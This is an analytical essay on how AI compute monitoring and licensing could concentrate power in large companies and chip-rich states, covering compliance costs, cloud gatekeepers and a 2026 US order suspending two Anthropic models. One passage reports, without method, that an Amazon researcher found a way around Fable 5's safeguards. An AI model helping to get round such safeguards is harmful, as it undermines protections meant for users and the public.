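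The Institute for Progress would reject any safeguard that creates a new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also want measures to target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to cost little if the danger proves unlikely. They are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm.

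The test is sensible, but applying it means predicting how later governments will behave. Each part of a system can also pass the test even if the whole would fail. A chip register, location checks, secure data centres and better verification hardware might each pass, but a government that already had them all would need only a software update and a new legal order to add a remote switch. Fist and colleagues themselves want faster work on verification technology. To apply their test strictly, they would have to consider what a hostile government could do with all the finished parts together, and favour hardware that physically can't read conversations or stop a chip.

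## Advantages for large companies and chip-rich states

Monitoring could concentrate power even if no official abused the monitoring system. Some critics think that rules and inspections would protect the largest AI companies from smaller rivals. Others worry that monitoring through chip makers and cloud companies would strengthen the states where those companies are based. A policy can have one of these effects without the other. The American licence rule for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad extended Washington's reach into data centres in Southeast Asia, but it also led Nvidia to temporarily suspend shipments there.

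### What the rules cost a small developer

A developer needs lawyers, testers and secure records whatever its size, so compliance takes a bigger share of a small company's budget. How much bigger depends on the compute threshold. Suppose that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. A basic audit costs $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' range:

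| Training run | Cost of renting the chips | Audit as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California's threshold) | $139 million | 0.4% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (the EU's threshold) | $14 million | 4% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.4 million | 43% |

The real shares would be lower, because developers also pay for staff, data and failed experiments. An audit would add little to the costs of a company that can afford to cross California's threshold. But the MIRI draft requires developers to get approval for runs above 10²² FLOP, and a run of that size costs about $14,000 at this price. A university group could easily spend more on the application than on the chips.

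Compliance costs of several hundred thousand dollars are plausible. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting up the quality-management system that the AI Act requires for high-risk products, such as hiring software, and about €71,000 a year maintaining it. The rules for large models are separate, but they also require documents, tests and staff.

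The thresholds in force cover few developers. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning predicted that year that there would be 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP. The number of developers should grow more slowly, since most release several models. Kumar and Manning also found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number of models, 14 to 16 a year.

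High thresholds can even help small companies, because only their bigger competitors have to comply. California's revenue test has a similar effect. In Europe, a company that adapts someone else's model usually takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

Licences threaten newcomers more than audits or reports do, because a developer has to wait for permission. If a start-up rents 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour each and leaves them idle for 90 days while a regulator decides, it loses about $43 million. A large company can use its chips to serve customers in the meantime.

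### Microsoft's licensing plan and the objection to it

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked Congress to license the most powerful AI models. A week later Microsoft endorsed the idea in *Governing AI* and proposed a scheme in which developers of highly capable models would need a licence. They would have to notify a regulator before large training runs, let outside experts test the models, and monitor the models after release. The models could run only in licensed data centres.

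Microsoft wanted the licensing plan to apply to only a "small number" of models. It expected several cloud companies to qualify for licences, and developers could also license their own data centres. But the plan would have stopped developers of highly capable models from competing by releasing them openly, because nobody can confine a model to licensed data centres after publishing its weights. Microsoft sold cloud services, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in a Microsoft data centre in Iowa.

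Adam Thierer replied within days with an essay, listed on the blog Technology Liberation Front, about a coming "battle over computational control". A week later, he and Neil Chilson made the economic case against licensing on the blog of the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group. They argued that established companies that help design the rules benefit from raising their rivals' costs, and that a licensing agency may then serve those companies instead of the public, which economists call regulatory capture. They expected a new AI agency to favour the leading companies over open-source developers.

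A Brookings commentary also called a licence a "vehicle for incumbent enrichment". Even Josh Hawley, a senator who supported licensing, told Axios (2023) that a system only major companies could comply with "would defeat the purpose".

But not all large companies wanted licences. According to Axios, Google and IBM preferred to leave AI to existing agencies, and IBM warned that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle". Companies that asked for rules also changed their minds. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision in 15 months. Large companies therefore seem to benefit from influence over the rules, whether they use it to strengthen or weaken them.

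R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* traces some of this influence to lawmakers who lack expertise in AI and turn to the companies they want to regulate, because many of the experts work there. High thresholds don't solve this problem. It would help more if governments employed their own testers, as the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute do, and published their standards for outsiders to criticise.

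### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

A government can reach thousands of AI developers through a few cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that these companies secure AI systems, keep records for governments, verify what their customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. Banks already do similar work to prevent money laundering. In September 2023 the Biden administration was considering requiring cloud companies to share information about their AI customers. Matsakis (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and groups worried about existential risks had proposed the idea.

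Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have the largest clouds, also develop AI models or invest in companies that do. If a competitor renting their chips moved 20,000 of them from answering requests to training, the cloud company's compliance staff would learn that the competitor was probably preparing a new model. A law could forbid the staff to tell their colleagues, but the competitor would have trouble proving a leak.

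Cloud companies might also turn away small customers. If checking a foreign customer costs a company $20,000 a year and its profit margin is 10 percent, it loses money on anyone who spends less than $200,000 a year. Banks have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms for this reason, even when those customers had done nothing wrong. Infonomena's *A License to Compute Would Concentrate Computation and Speech, Stifling Both* predicts that start-ups would become even more dependent on the biggest data centres.

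The usual reply is that this dependence already exists. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls chip-making and cloud computing highly concentrated and names the same three cloud companies. Economies of scale explain part of this concentration. The AI Now Institute also blames public policy for the demand for compute and its scarcity, which together put these companies and their suppliers in a dominant position. Regulators had barely started monitoring AI, so monitoring didn't create that position.

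However, monitoring could give governments a reason to preserve market concentration. An inspector can compare the records of three memory makers much more easily than those of thirty. A government that had built its checks around Nvidia and three American clouds might hesitate to break those companies up, or to help a new competitor whose equipment was unfamiliar to inspectors. The government could reduce this problem by setting a standard for records that any data centre could meet, and by paying for the checks on small customers.

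### The open-weights letter

Three years after proposing licences, Microsoft organised a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, argues that these models create competition between developers, cloud providers and chip makers, and that customers can adapt them, keep their data to themselves and change suppliers. It adds that if a few closed models dominate, a single failure could affect everyone who depends on them.

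The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). They include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They want lawmakers to respond to demonstrated harms and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

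Microsoft could consistently support both the licences and the letter if it thinks open models are not yet capable enough to need a licence. But a requirement to run the most capable models in licensed data centres would eventually conflict with the letter. Both positions also suit a company that rents out chips, though that doesn't make the argument about competition wrong. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also warns that rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed ones and leave the lead in open models to other countries.

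*Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, from the left-wing site Truthout, attacks both this letter and "Pacing the Frontier", the AI employees' statement published four days later. It predicts a two-tier system in which organisations everywhere come to depend on AI while a few companies keep the most powerful models, the chips and the data centres. It argues that pacing would add to these companies' influence, because governments would need them to explain the dangers and help write the rules. Neither letter addresses whether the public may refuse the technology.

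Truthout is right that a free model does not come with the chips to run it. A large company can customise a model with its private data and serve it to millions of people, while most individuals can run only smaller models. But Truthout accepts that open weights can make organisations in poorer countries more independent and help them adapt models to local languages. A hospital that has downloaded a model can at least move it to another data centre if the first raises its prices, whereas a customer of a closed model depends on the model's developer wherever the chips are.

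Truthout calls for the public, workers and affected communities to have power over data centres and over how organisations use AI. This would address ownership more directly than either letter does. A public body would still have to buy chips from the same suppliers and could favour its own projects when deciding who may use the chips.

### Where the compute is and who controls it

Epoch AI's count of the world's frontier chips attributes about 5.5 percent of them to China, but it shows much more about who owns the chips than about which countries they are in.

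An earlier Epoch dataset, from 2025, covered about 500 large AI clusters, perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. About 75 percent of their computing power was in the United States, about 15 percent in China, and 10 percent elsewhere. These shares could be quite inaccurate, because companies and governments don't disclose all their clusters.

In 2025, researchers at Oxford University found data centres that rent out compute for AI in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 percent of these centres, and there were almost none in Africa or South America.

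Oxford researchers Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu distinguish between the country where a data centre stands, the country of the company that runs it and the country that supplies its chips. Malaysia, for example, would not have much control over AI compute on its territory if the data centre belonged to Amazon and contained Nvidia chips. Malaysia could inspect the building or cut off its power, but the United States could demand Amazon's records or stop it from buying more chips.

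*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) cites Farrell and Newman on how control of data and computing strengthens states. They describe two advantages for a country at the centre of a network. It can watch what passes through, and it can cut others off. The United States gained both from SWIFT's payment records. Monitoring run through American companies could give it the same advantages over compute. Nvidia's location tool already sends data from foreign data centres to an American company, and a 2018 law lets American authorities with a warrant obtain data that American cloud companies store abroad.

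Some supporters of monitoring want to preserve this advantage. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends identity checks on cloud customers, but says governments must balance such measures against "maintaining US influence and industry power". Officials in India or Brazil have good reason to worry about that aim, though it may reassure American officials.

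The Biden administration went further in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which classified every country, Lennart Heim said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and American rivals could buy almost none. Poland and Switzerland were in the middle group, even though Poland is in NATO.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the middle group would buy from China instead, WorldECR (2025) reports. Microsoft had a commercial interest in selling to these countries, and China had few advanced chips to spare. But Smith identified a real limit on American power, because customers who fear being cut off have a reason to find another supplier. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

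### The order that shut off Fable 5

The US government has already used its control over foreigners' access to American AI. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied both inside and outside the United States, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

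CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that Americans lost access too, although the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied. Separating customers by nationality would have been difficult because many companies had built the models into their own products. A request from an American software company, for example, might originate with a German employee or customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

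Access returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issued its order and Anthropic disabled both models | No customers |
| 26 June | The department exempted a list of "trusted partners" | The listed partners, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | The department withdrew the licence requirement | Still only the listed partners |
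| 1 July | Anthropic began restoring access | Ordinary customers again, for Fable 5 |

The public was without Fable 5 for 19 days. According to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*, an unnamed source said that more than 100 companies and institutions, including many of America's largest companies, had access to Mythos 5 after the partial release. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the exemption also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees. Foreigners who worked for a listed American company thus regained access before most people in their own countries.

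According to Reddie, the department acted after an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told the government. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the danger. In its view, the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the danger, but customers had little other information with which to judge the order.

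Amazon may have acted responsibly, but it has also invested in Anthropic, rents chips to it and sells its own models. If governments relied more on cloud companies to report problems, the warnings would often come from companies with such mixed interests, and governments would need independent testers to check those warnings.

Frenkel and Swanson, in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, report that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, inform the government of malicious activity, and work with it on standards for these and future models. The department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Other countries received no comparable promises, although the UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

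OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Altman said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". Smith told Fortune (2026) that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would protect American companies better than it would protect foreign customers, unless the law also gave those customers a right to be heard.

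The case weakens the claim that global monitoring would create American control over AI, because the United States did all this through its authority over the company, without a treaty, a chip register or foreign inspectors. But monitoring could extend that authority to models the United States can't reach this way. The June order would not have affected a Kenyan university running Qwen on its own chips. If those chips needed a regular digital licence from an American regulator, the United States could stop them too.

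### What other governments ask for

Many governments want a say in AI rules that others make. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. The General Assembly has since created a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI governance open to every country. These give smaller states a forum and some shared evidence, but not access to compute or the power to inspect anyone.

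Governments also want the knowledge to make their own decisions. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists uneven governance capacity as one of four reasons for states to cooperate. For example, a small country might have a good consumer-protection agency but nobody who can test a frontier model. Shared audit results would help it decide whether to allow one.

Other plans aim to secure more compute. By 2025 India's government was subsidising access to about 38,000 AI chips. The EU plans up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali backed a proposed $60 billion fund for compute, data and skills. These are sensible responses to the June order, but most of the chips for each plan would come from American companies.

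The cost also rules out full independence for many countries. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s would cost $3.1 billion, excluding the building and electricity. That is roughly a tenth of the Kenyan government's annual budget. Countries in this position would do better to secure a smaller cluster, which could run open-weight models for essential services such as hospitals and schools, than to try to train a frontier model.

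Each of these demands would protect a country from a different problem. If Kenya had held a seat on an international board, it could have objected to the June order. Shared test results would have helped it judge whether the order was justified. But Kenya's services would have kept working that night only if it had another supplier or ran a model on its own machines.

### Would a world body spread power?

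International bodies can preserve the inequality that existed when states created them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers. After India's first test in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed among themselves on conditions for selling it. Countries without that technology had already joined a treaty that promised them help with peaceful uses, and the exporters' conditions were added to the treaty's own.

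The MIRI draft would give the United States and China a veto each. Neither would sign if the other 190 or so countries could outvote it. The draft would halt the race between the two powers, but other countries would lose the chance to catch up and would still depend on them.

Voting rules could be fairer than this. Suppose a body has 100 members and gives out half its votes equally and half in proportion to compute, using the shares in Epoch's 2025 dataset:

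| Member | Equal votes | Votes for compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 37.5% | 38% |
| China | 0.5% | 7.5% | 8% |
| The other 98 members | 49% | 5% | 54% |

If the other 98 members voted together, they could win any vote that needed a simple majority. But if decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, the United States alone could block them. The IAEA instead gives each country on its 35-member board one vote. It reserves 13 seats for countries with the most advanced nuclear technology in the world or their region, and all IAEA members elect the other 22.

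Votes would matter less than usual, however, because most of the chips would still be in a few countries. If a board voted to restore Kenya's access to a model, the United States could ignore the decision. A body that only inspected chips would mostly help its strongest members monitor one another. To protect smaller countries, a treaty would also need to limit what host states may do on their own. It could require them to give reasons, continue essential services during a dispute and accept a quick independent review. A world body with such rules could give smaller countries more protection than they had in June 2026.

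The nuclear system also offers a model for protecting countries that lose their supplier. The IAEA keeps a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that cannot buy fuel on the commercial market through no fault of their own. An AI reserve could keep chips and approved models in several countries, ready to run essential services. It would cost more to maintain than the uranium reserve, because AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. It would also have to buy replacements from the same few suppliers, so its members would need a binding promise that the states where those suppliers are based would keep allowing the sales.
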